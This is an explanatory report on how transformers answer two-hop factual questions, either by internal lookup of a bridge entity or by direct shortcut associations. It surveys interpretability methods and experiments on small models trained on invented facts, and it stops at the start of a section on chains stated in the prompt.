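# Multi-step lookup and shortcut circuits in transformers, and how chain-of-thought interacts with each

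## Two ways to answer a two-step question

Large language models can answer many questions that involve chaining two facts together. For example, completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" involves the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A model can reach "Austin" by internally retrieving Texas and then its capital, or by using a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned in training, without using Texas at all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, study which of these happens. They call the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation a circuit.

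Both routes give the same answer until a fact changes. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games. If a developer edits a model to change the host country from Japan to France, the model will answer Europe if it works through the country, but it will still answer Asia if it has a direct link from "next Olympic Games" to "Asia".

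### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One run through the whole model is called a forward pass, and it produces one output token. To write a sentence, the model runs again for each token, with its earlier output added to the input.

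Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If x is the vector at some position, and a and m are the outputs of attention and the MLP there, then layer ℓ computes

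x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

The stream is therefore a running sum. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so within a single pass, layer 10 cannot use what layer 20 computes.

Much of a model's factual knowledge appears to sit in the MLPs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a deliberately simple picture, in which one neuron stands for "Golden Gate Bridge", another for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them encodes the fact. Real networks store facts more densely than one neuron each would allow. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat a fact as a pair of vectors, a key k (the thing asked about) and a value v (the thing to retrieve). The simplest memory of this kind is one matrix that sums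 the products of all the pairs:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by the key k₁ gives mostly v₁, plus cross-talk from every other fact whose key resembles k₁. Recall succeeds when the right value scores higher than every other value. Garcia and colleagues prove that an MLP is equivalent to a memory of this type once its inputs are suitably transformed. In their test transformers, attention delivered a slightly noisy key, so the whole network answered correctly only when the right value outscored the others by a clear margin. They could also change what a transformer recalled by replacing its MLP with one that stored new facts. This is direct causal evidence, though it comes from small models built for the purpose.

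Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two pretrained models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall single facts when given prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: Apple). First, early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the final position. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Attention did the extraction in about 70% of predictions. The attention heads involved (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) often held subject-attribute links in their own weights, so the MLPs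 are the main fact store but not the only one.

### Lookup paths, shortcut paths and parallel algorithms

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write a relation as a function that takes one entity to another. For Dallas, r₁ is "the state containing" and r₂ is "the capital of", so that r₁(Dallas) = Texas and r₂(Texas) = Austin. The general two-hop question is

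r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃,

where e₁ is the subject, e₃ is the answer, and e₂ = r₁(e₁) is the bridge entity, which the question never names.

A lookup path is a computation that forms the bridge internally and uses it to retrieve the answer. In the simplest version, early layers retrieve Texas at the position of "Dallas", attention carries it to the end of the prompt, and a later layer combines it with "capital" to retrieve Austin. Because layers run in order, the lookup fails if the network stores the link from Texas to Austin only in layers below the one where Texas first appears, even though it answers the two questions correctly when they are asked separately.

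A shortcut path reaches the answer without using the bridge. There are several kinds, and they fail in different circumstances. The simplest is a memorised question-answer pair, where the training text contained the same sentence or a very similar one and the model reproduces its ending. Rewording the question may be enough to make this shortcut fail.

An association between subject and answer is harder to remove, because it does not depend on the wording. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together in many training passages, and that alone can favour the right answer. Ju and colleagues describe the stored link as a composite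 relation, which treats "continent of the host country" as a single step. They counted how often the subject and answer of 3,000 multi-hop questions appear together in Wikipedia, and found that more than two thirds of the pairs did so at least once. Twitter and the United States of America, the subject and answer of a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, appear together 35,435 times. Such counts show that a model had the opportunity to learn a shortcut, but showing that it did so takes evidence from the model itself.

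A model can also guess the answer from the relation alone. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model that ignores Scarlett Johansson and guesses the most frequent host will be right. In the Dallas prompt, the words "capital of the state" limit the answer to about fifty cities. Researchers can detect this kind of guess by deleting the subject and checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

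Surface heuristics exploit the form of the text. For example, a question about the capital of the country where the Mexico City Metro runs contains its own answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a less obvious case from arithmetic. Models treated a series of operations as if their order did not matter, which worked on fixed templates but failed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

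Some theory papers use "shortcut" for something different, an exact method that solves a chain in fewer layers than the chain has steps. This report calls that a parallel algorithm. For example, a network could apply eight functions one after another in eight rounds. It could also merge neighbouring pairs into four combined functions, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. Regrouping gives the same answer on every input because every link still enters the computation. If one link changes, the output changes as it should, whereas a Dallas-to-Austin association would still give Austin. Regrouping gains little with only two hops, so the distinction matters mainly for longer chains.

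### Looking inside and intervening

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though the network ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues use it to measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge. They take the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" and compute the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then check whether this score is higher than it is for "the singer of 'Thriller'". The comparison is useful because a single score can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Training fits the unembedding to the final layer, and a middle layer may represent the same concept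 differently.

Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode a vector. The researcher takes the vector at one position and layer while the model processes a source prompt, inserts it in place of a dummy token in a second prompt, and lets the model continue the text. If the continuation mentions Texas, the researcher counts Texas as decodable from that vector. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the method, shows that the logit lens is a special case of it. The method often gets readable output from early layers, but that output is noisy, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) filter it before drawing conclusions in *Layer-Order Inversion*. The second run can also use all the model's stored facts, so a vector that contains only "Dallas" could produce "Texas" if the model retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas after the insertion.

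Activation patching changes the computation and watches the output. It uses three runs. In the clean run the model processes the original prompt. In the corrupted run it processes a damaged one, with random noise added to the vector for Dallas, say, or with Oakland in its place. In the patched run the researcher copies a single activation from one of these runs into the other. Liu and colleagues copy corrupted activations into the clean run and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls:

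effect = P(clean) − P(patched).

A large drop means the answer depended on that activation. Copying in the other direction, from clean to corrupted, shows whether one activation is enough to restore the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and measure of success can change the conclusions drawn about the same model. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into abnormal states, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

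### Four tests of rising strength

The weakest evidence for a lookup path is that a lens or probe can decode the bridge, Texas, somewhere in the activations. Geva and colleagues found that the vector for a subject fills up with many kinds of attributes whatever the question is. In GPT-2, the top tokens for the "Iron Man" vector included "Marvel", "armor", "Stark" and "comics". So Texas may well be readable at "Dallas" even if the network then answers by direct association. Failure to find the bridge is no more conclusive, because lenses often fail.

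The order in which entities become decodable does not settle the matter either. Liu and colleagues found that on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer was readable at the last token from about layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject only between layers 5 and 6. An early guess alongside a slower lookup could produce that order, but a strict hop-by-hop lookup could not. They did not see this reversal on two-hop questions.

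A better test is to remove the bridge and check whether the answer becomes less likely. If suppressing the Texas component of the residual stream makes the probability of Austin collapse, then something downstream was using that component. But suppression may also remove whatever shares directions with Texas, such as a general representation of American geography, and the probability may fall for that reason instead. A null result is also ambiguous, because networks often have redundant routes to the same output, and one can take over when another fails.

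Swapping the bridge avoids much of this. The researcher replaces Texas with California and checks whether the model now answers Sacramento, a city that general damage would be very unlikely to produce. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. A successful swap shows that later layers can take a state and return its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came by that route, because a strong enough injection of California can overwhelm a shortcut that normally contributes a good deal. The place of the swap also matters, because if the researcher copies an activation from a prompt about Oakland and that activation already contains Sacramento, the experiment transplants the answer along with the bridge.

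In the fourth test, the model learns two facts separately, never sees them together in training, and must then answer a question that combines them. Success rules out a memorised pair and a subject-answer association, since the model had no chance to learn either. A control is still needed to rule out guessing from the relation. This test gives the strongest evidence that a network can compose facts, but it requires control over the training data, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented facts. It also doesn't show which route the same network takes for a familiar question like the Dallas one, where a shortcut is available.

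Failure on the fourth test also needs interpretation, because a network can hold both facts and lack only the link between them. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes models that learned both hops but still failed on new combinations. Activation patching indicated that the bridge token was not connecting the two hops. The paper traces this to a mismatch between the bridge as an output of the first hop and the bridge as an input to the second. In terms of keys and values, the first lookup returns Texas as a value, but nothing in training has forced that value to work as a key. The paper proposes adding training sequences that map each bridge entity to itself.

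A lookup path can pass all four tests while a shortcut also operates in the same forward pass. The residual stream is a sum, so if a lookup and an association both raise the score of "Austin", their effects add. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect models to combine several pathways in one prediction, from shallow word co-occurrence to multi-hop reasoning, and Lindsey and colleagues report a lookup and a shortcut side by side on the Dallas prompt itself. So for a given prompt, it makes more sense to ask how much each path contributes than which one the model uses.

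### When the model writes the steps down

Everything so far concerns direct answers, which the model gives without writing any steps first. In chain-of-thought (CoT), the model writes its reasoning as text before the answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is". Each written token becomes part of the input to every later forward pass. Attention can therefore read "Texas" from the first layer onward, and the model only has to answer a one-hop question.

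The model can use the word it has written, but it may not. The final pass could use "Texas" from the text to retrieve the state's capital. The shortcut from Dallas could also continue alongside this lookup, since "Dallas" is still in the prompt. The survey by Pan and colleagues cites work that found such parallel processing, with a direct attempt at the answer running alongside the step-by-step one until the two converge in later layers. A third possibility is that the answer was fixed before the first step, in which case the reasoning is a rationalisation and the answer would have been Austin whatever the steps contained.

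Ju and colleagues offer early evidence that written steps shift the balance towards lookup. In GPT-J, they compared the neurons that mattered for a multi-hop question with those that mattered for its single-hop parts. For questions whose subject and answer often co-occur, the overlap was 2.89% with direct answers and 3.46% with CoT. The increase fits a shift towards lookup, but it is small, and both figures are so low that the comparison misses most of what drives the answer.

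Changing the written step separates the possibilities better. Suppose we replace the model's "Texas" with "California" and let it continue. If the lookup uses the written step and nothing else contributes, the answer becomes Sacramento, and the step is load-bearing, meaning that changing it changes the final answer. If the answer was fixed in advance, it stays Austin. If a shortcut is still running, the result depends on which path is stronger, and the model may answer Sacramento with less confidence or still answer Austin. An unchanged answer could therefore come from either a strong shortcut or a decision made before the first step, and telling them apart requires looking at the activations before the model starts to write.

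## Small transformers trained on invented facts

To test whether a model can combine facts it learned separately, researchers need to control its training data. They do this by training small transformers from scratch on invented worlds, where they write every fact and decide which facts to chain together.

### A lookup circuit that forms late

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that much of the later work copies. Its invented world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single meaningless token. Every entity has 20 relations, and each relation leads to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question is a string of three tokens (subject, first relation, second relation), and an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer has to predict the answer.

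The model learns each fact on its own. In-distribution facts, 95% of the total, also appear in two-hop training examples, while out-of-distribution facts do not.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the held-out in-distribution combinations. With further training, this accuracy approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late change from memorising to generalising "grokking". On combinations of out-of-distribution facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

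Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and activation patching to checkpoints saved during training to see what had changed inside the model. The finished circuit is a lookup path with two stages. The layers up to layer 5 retrieve the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The layers above combine that entity with the second relation and retrieve the answer.

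In the early model, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity at the same position, but replacing the activation there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew only during grokking. So for a long time the network represented the bridge entity without using it, and most likely stored each two-hop example separately.

Training eventually replaces the memorised answers with the two-stage circuit because that circuit has less to store. When the ratio of two-hop training examples to single in-distribution facts, φ, is 7.2, a memorising circuit has to store about 274,000 two-hop examples on top of the single facts, whereas the two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the circuit that stores less, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the switch happen sooner. Raising φ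 had the same effect. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on held-back questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the invented world while keeping φ fixed did not speed up the switch, which suggests that the mix of data matters more here than the amount.

The same layout explains the failure on out-of-distribution facts. Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if some training example uses it as a second hop, and no example uses these facts that way. Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for instance to identify which is older. This task also takes two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the lower layers can fetch both at once. Here the model did generalise to out-of-distribution facts. Evidently it can use facts it has only seen on their own, as long as the task requires them in the layers that store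 them.

### Which hop fails

Wang and colleagues used out-of-distribution facts for both hops of their hardest test, so either hop could have caused the failures. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the hops separately in a similar invented world. The model first memorised the training examples, then learned to answer held-back combinations of in-distribution facts, and much later began to answer questions whose first fact was out-of-distribution. It continued to fail on questions whose second fact was out-of-distribution.

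The second-hop requirement applies to each fact individually. Ye and colleagues removed every training example that used certain in-distribution facts as a second hop, but still allowed those facts as first hops. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts second and did as well as before on the rest. In the Dallas example, a network can learn that Austin is the capital of Texas and use that fact to start a chain, but be unable to use it to finish one. A model trained only on two-hop examples, without single facts, still learned to combine in-distribution facts, though it took longer.

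Ye and colleagues also swapped the bridge entity between questions with different second relations. If the vector for Texas is moved from the Dallas question into a question about another state's governor, the swap works when the model names the governor of Texas, which answers neither original question. Swaps worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, and almost never while the model was still memorising. This is good evidence that the trained network passes a reusable bridge entity from one lookup to the next.

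Their measurements also show that a model can fail to combine two facts even when the bridge entity can be decoded from it. During the memorising stage, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases when the first fact was in-distribution, although the model could not yet combine facts. In the second stage, it recovered 81.3% of the bridge entities that came from out-of-distribution facts, but the model still failed on those questions. As accuracy improved, the vectors for one bridge entity, reached from different subjects, moved closer together until they pointed in nearly the same direction.

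Ye and colleagues call the success with out-of-distribution first facts "illusory". No training example teaches the model to start a chain from such a fact. The fact's bridge vector comes to match the others only because many in-distribution facts lead to the same entity. The third stage appeared when 80% of the facts were in-distribution, but not at 50% or 30%. Still, "illusory" seems too strong as a description of what the network computes. The network forms the bridge entity and uses it in the second lookup, so this is a lookup path, although it depends on the mix of training data.

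### The data cost of an extra hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the experiment to three and four hops. Their facts and questions cover 500 names and 20 relations and are written as English sentences, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on all the single facts and a sample of the questions.

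After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9% of held-back two-hop questions correctly. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, its accuracy was only 2.5% and 2.0%. Three hops needed 200,000 examples, and four hops needed two million. The improvement was abrupt, since accuracy on four hops was still only 6.3% with one million examples. Two million is one eighth of all the four-hop questions possible in this world, so the model did generalise to many combinations it had never seen, but only after training on many examples of the same length.

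Yao and colleagues attribute the extra data needed for more hops to the number of possible relation sequences, which multiplies by 20 with each hop. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the base amount of data was enough for four hops. But this restriction may shorten the chain as well as reduce the number of combinations, because the network can treat two relations that never vary as a single composite relation and go straight to the third entity.

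Once trained, the four-hop model did its lookups in order. Yao and colleagues patched in activations from questions that differed in just one of the entities along the chain. Changing the first bridge entity had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect in deeper layers. These effects all occurred at the last token of the prompt, whereas in the models of Wang and Ye the bridge entity is represented at the first relation. Word order probably explains the difference, because an English question of this form names the subject last and earlier positions cannot attend to it.

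The order of training also matters. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop, it needed only five times the base amount for four hops instead of a hundred times. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less. Apparently the network can add a lookup to a working circuit far more easily than it can build the whole chain at once.

### Why the second hop fails

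Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give the most detailed account so far of the failing second hop. They rebuilt Wang's world with 38,000 in-distribution facts, 2,000 out-of-distribution facts and 273,600 two-hop training examples, and trained an eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps. They then tested every combination of the two kinds of fact. The table compares this standard model with one of their two repairs, a looped version described below.

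| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | about 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | over 80% | 97% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | near 0% | 97% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | near 0% | 84% |

In the standard model, then, success depends only on the second fact. The logit lens again suggested that the first hop ends at layer 5. At that layer, the bridge entity was clearly readable at the first relation, and in the layers above, the answer began to rise at the second relation.

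Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model has one common representation for each bridge entity. They took a two-hop question from training and replaced the layer-5 vector for the bridge with a vector for the same entity from a different single fact. In the running example, this would mean replacing the Texas vector from "Dallas" with the one from "Houston". If the two are interchangeable, the answer should still be Austin.

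An unchanged answer could also mean that the model ignores that position, so they also replaced the vector with random noise, and accuracy dropped. To rule out that the second relation's position already held the answer, they swapped in the vector for the same relation from a question with a different answer. With these controls, vectors from in-distribution facts became interchangeable at about the time the model learned to answer held-back in-distribution questions. Vectors from out-of-distribution facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on questions that begin with such a fact.

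The first hop works for both kinds of fact, so the failure must come from what the upper layers do next. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on a single fact never teaches the upper layers to retrieve anything. When the model learns "Texas, capital, Austin" as a single fact, the lower layers can find Austin by themselves, and the upper layers only need to convert its internal vector into an output token.

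A linear-mapping test supports this. If the upper layers merely convert a finished result, one matrix should be able to imitate them:

h(8) ≈ A h(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the vector at the relation's position after layer ℓ and A is a matrix fitted on some examples and tested on others. For single facts, the fit from layer 5 to the final layer was almost perfect. For two-hop questions it was clearly worse at layer 5 and improved over the layers above, as one would expect if the network were still bringing the bridge and the second relation together.

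A good linear fit describes the input and output of the upper layers but doesn't show what those layers depend on, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention in three layers at a time. When they cut the second relation off from the bridge's position in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. When they cut a single fact's relation off from its subject in the same layers, accuracy fell only slightly. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effects. This causal evidence makes the explanation convincing for this model. On a two-hop question, Texas becomes available at layer 5, which is past the only layers that store its capital.

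### Repairing the second hop

If that diagnosis is right, teaching the missing facts to the upper layers should be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this by further training only layers 6 to 8. They collected the layer-5 vectors for entities and relations from two-hop training questions, paired them up to represent the 2,000 out-of-distribution facts, and fed the pairs directly into layer 6. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would not lose its other abilities. Accuracy on the two failing kinds of question rose substantially, even though the model still saw no two-hop question that used an out-of-distribution fact. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for their account, because changing the supposed cause reduced the failure.

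The other repair changes the architecture. In a looped transformer, the same layers run more than once, and each round's output becomes the next round's input. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so whatever the network learns about Texas in the first round is also available in the second. Wang and colleagues had already reported in an appendix that sharing weights this way allowed some out-of-distribution composition, though the model learned it slowly.

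For the second round to work, the vector for Texas that the first round produces must resemble the vector for Texas when it appears in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 of a two-hop question and the layer-1 vector for the same entity as an input token. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

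The looped figures in the table come from the paper's main comparison. An appendix gives lower figures for weight sharing, around 80% when the first fact is out-of-distribution and 60% when both are. The difference may be due to depth, since looped models with more layers generalised better and a four-layer one reached only about 10% on the hardest questions. Weight sharing therefore helps but does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work reached nearly 100% on the hardest questions by training the model to write out the bridge entity.

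### Unseen combinations without a lookup

All these models saw many two-hop examples in training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* examines a harder case, in which training contains single facts but no two-hop examples. Standard models fail in this case. When training also included identity examples, which map a bridge entity to itself, models answered combinations they had never seen, and accuracy closely followed the share of bridge entities that had an identity example.

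Adding the extra examples also works in a model with a single layer, which has no later layer to perform a second lookup, so the remedy's success doesn't show that it connected two lookups. The single-layer model gives every input token a row of scores, one for each possible output. It adds up the rows of the tokens in the prompt and picks the output with the highest total.

A small example with two subjects, Dallas and Oakland, shows how this can work. The training examples are "Dallas, state → Texas", "Texas, capital → Austin", "Texas → Texas" and the corresponding ones for Oakland. In each example, the right output must win by at least 1. The following rows meet that requirement, but they are an illustration, not the weights of a trained model.

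| Input token | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Oakland | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Texas | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| California | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| state | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| capital | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

For "Dallas, state", the totals are 1.25 for Texas, 0.25 for California, 0.25 for Austin and −0.25 for Sacramento, so the model outputs Texas. For the unseen question "Dallas, state, capital", the totals in the same order are 0.25, −0.75, 1.25 and 0.75, so the model outputs Austin.

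That last sum doesn't use the Texas row. The word "capital" adds the same amount to both capitals, so the 0.5 in the Dallas row determines which one the model answers. If someone edited the Texas row to make Houston the state's capital, the model would still answer Austin to the question about Dallas. This is a shortcut path by the definition used here, even though no training example contained both Dallas and Austin.

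### Where the direct link comes from

If the 0.5 were 0, the model would still fit all the training data, but Austin and Sacramento would tie on the unseen question. The paper attributes the link to the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find, and takes the central step of this explanation from *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

The score table W is the product of two matrices that the model trains separately, an embedding matrix E and an output matrix P. Among the solutions that fit the data with a given margin, long training tends towards one with small weights in E and P. The smallest pair of factors for a given W has a size equal to W's nuclear norm:

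‖W‖* = minimum of ½(‖E‖² + ‖P‖²) over all E and P with EP = W,

where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. The nuclear norm is also the sum of the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W uses each of its independent patterns. It tends to be small when many rows are multiples of a few shared patterns, so training has a reason to reuse a pattern it already needs.

In the example, everything that separates the Dallas chain from the Oakland chain fits into a block of four numbers. The first row holds a city's scores for its own state and its own capital, and the second row holds the state's scores for the same two outputs:

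M = [1, s; 2, 1].

Here s is the direct link from city to capital. The other numbers follow from the training examples. The score from Texas to Austin must be at least 1 for Austin to beat Sacramento. "Texas" on its own must produce Texas and beat Austin by a further 1, so that score must be 2. For a block of this size the nuclear norm is

‖M‖* = √(1 + s² + 4 + 1 + 2|1 − 2s|).

With no direct link (s = 0) this is √8, or about 2.83. It falls to 2.5 at s = 0.5 and rises to 3 at s = 1. The minimum is at 0.5 because the Dallas row is then half the Texas row, so both are multiples of one pattern. Adding the link and adjusting the "state" row to keep the margins also lowers the norm of the whole table, from about 7.21 to 7.00.

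Without the "Texas → Texas" examples, the 2 can drop to 0, which leaves a block with 1s on the diagonal and a norm of 2. No value of s lowers the norm further, so training does not favor a link between Dallas and Austin. When s and the relation rows are all zero, the question "Dallas, state, capital" gives Texas a score of 1 and everything else 0, so the model answers with the bridge entity, Texas, instead of Austin.

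The paper proves the general version for its one-layer model, under a technical assumption about the form of the solution. If the training data includes identity examples and enough subjects, the model answers every unseen two-hop question correctly, but without identity examples it gets all of them wrong.

The argument depends on the model training E and P as separate matrices. If it trained W directly, keeping the weights small would mean keeping the sum of W's squared entries small, and a link of 0.5 in the block above raises that sum from 6 to 6.25. This matches Huang and colleagues' finding that a one-layer attention model linked facts when its output and value matrices were separate, but not when a single matrix replaced them. They also found that models link facts this way whether or not the facts are related. After fine-tuning on invented people, some of whom both lived in Paris and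 programmed in Java, language models tended to infer that other Paris residents programmed in Java.

### What happens with more branching

A one-layer model is a useful substitute for a deep one only if the two behave alike. To compare them, the identity-bridge paper varies the number of first-hop relations, C, from 1 to 9. Each subject has one chain at C = 1 and nine at C = 9, each through a different bridge entity.

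With identity examples, standard GPT-2 and three more modern designs, in the styles of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma, were almost perfect at C = 1. Their accuracy fell steadily as C grew, with GPT-2 closely tracking the one-layer model. This decline would be expected from a direct link. With nine chains, the Dallas row has to give high scores to several answers at once, and a relation token adds the same scores whatever the subject is, so it is poorly suited to picking out the answer for this subject. A lookup would not have this problem, because each relation would lead to its own bridge entity.

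The paper also finds that GPT-2's scores for single tokens form the same pattern as the one-layer model's, including the link from subject to answer. Together, these results make it likely that GPT-2 relies on the shortcut in this setting. They don't prove it, because two different mechanisms could decline at similar rates. Swapping the bridge vector on questions GPT-2 answers correctly would be a more direct test.

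Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the accuracy at high C. In those models, the vector for "subject, first relation" also moved towards the vector for the bridge entity as an input, much as in Zhang's looped models. This suggests the same training data can lead to either a shortcut or something closer to a lookup, depending on how strongly the training procedure favours simple solutions.

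These results weaken the test on separately learned facts, which had seemed to rule out an association between subject and answer. The identity-bridge model forms one as a by-product of fitting the single facts. Success on unseen combinations rules out a memorised answer, but only an intervention on the bridge entity can show that the model looked anything up.

Ye and colleagues have that evidence for their models, because their swaps produced the answer that belonged to the inserted entity. Wang's and Zhang's networks also answer questions in a world where each subject has about 400 two-hop chains. Direct links already struggle with nine, so they would be unlikely to handle 400. The evidence for a second lookup is less complete for Zhang's looped models. The similarity measurements and the logit lens results are both consistent with one, but neither method replaces the bridge entity with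 another to see whether the answer changes to match.

### How far the results carry over to pretrained models

Some of the findings also hold in more realistic settings. Yao and colleagues found the same need for large amounts of training data in pretrained GPT-2 models, and in larger versions with up to 770 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained looped models on real facts from Wikidata, worded in natural language. They limited how often any one answer could follow a given pair of relations, so that guessing from the relations would not work well. The GPT-style model answered 79% of questions correctly when the second fact was out-of-distribution, and 66% when both facts were.

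The main difficulty is that real data may contain too few two-hop examples for the two-stage circuit to form. In Wang's experiments the circuit depended on a high ratio of two-hop examples to single facts, and Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at about 5.4. They cite an estimate of only 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a standard set of multi-hop questions built from Wikipedia. To get above the threshold, they had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata, centred on 100 well-connected people. Pan and colleagues also report that natural text often has too few connections to trigger the shift from memorising to generalising, although adding synthetic two-hop examples can make up the shortfall. If the threshold applies to large models at all, they should have lookup circuits for some densely connected subjects and lack them for many others. Consistent with this, the survey describes work on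 large-scale pretraining in which different domains made the shift at different times.

Networks may also differ in where they store facts. The explanation of the failing second hop assumes that facts are stored in the weights of particular layers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small models that instead stored facts in the subjects' embeddings and used the MLP as a general selector. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded an entirely new set of facts, the MLP still selected the right answers without further training. Their main experiments concern single facts, so the results do not contradict Zhang's account of two-hop questions. But they show that trained models can store facts in more than one way, and a large model may use several.

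Pretraining may also supply some of what the toy models lack. Language models get constant practice at repeating words from their input, and the identity-bridge paper found that checkpoints of OLMo, an openly published language model, could reliably repeat bridge entities on request. This practice could give them the benefit of the identity examples without anyone adding those examples to the training data, but it could equally give them the shortcut.

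The paper offers some evidence for the shortcut in larger models. After fine-tuning on single facts, models assigned a higher probability to the correct two-hop answer even when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". The increase was largest on questions the models could answer. A direct link from the novel to the city would explain this, but so would a lookup. Because a novel has no birthplace, a capable model may well fill in the missing author and then retrieve the author's birthplace.

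The small models are probably most useful for predicting how large models behave. If large models resemble them, the first hop should work more reliably than the second, and a fact should be easier to use as a second hop if the training text often used it that way. Wang and colleagues point out that the first prediction matches early results on pretrained models, which showed good evidence for the first hop and much weaker evidence for the second. Ye and colleagues more cautiously describe their own findings as "preliminary guidance", since large models hold far richer knowledge and may connect it by other means.

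## Transformers that follow a chain stated in the prompt

A prompt can state every fact a question needs, such as "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." The model can then get each fact by attending to earlier text and needs its weights only for the method. The models in the last section failed at the second hop because they had stored some facts only in layers below the one where the bridge entity appeared. That obstacle is gone here because every layer can attend to the prompt, so the limit is how many lookups fit into the model's layers. Researchers can also reassign the names in every prompt, which rules out a remembered association between subject and answer, though the model could still guess or use surface heuristics.

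### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

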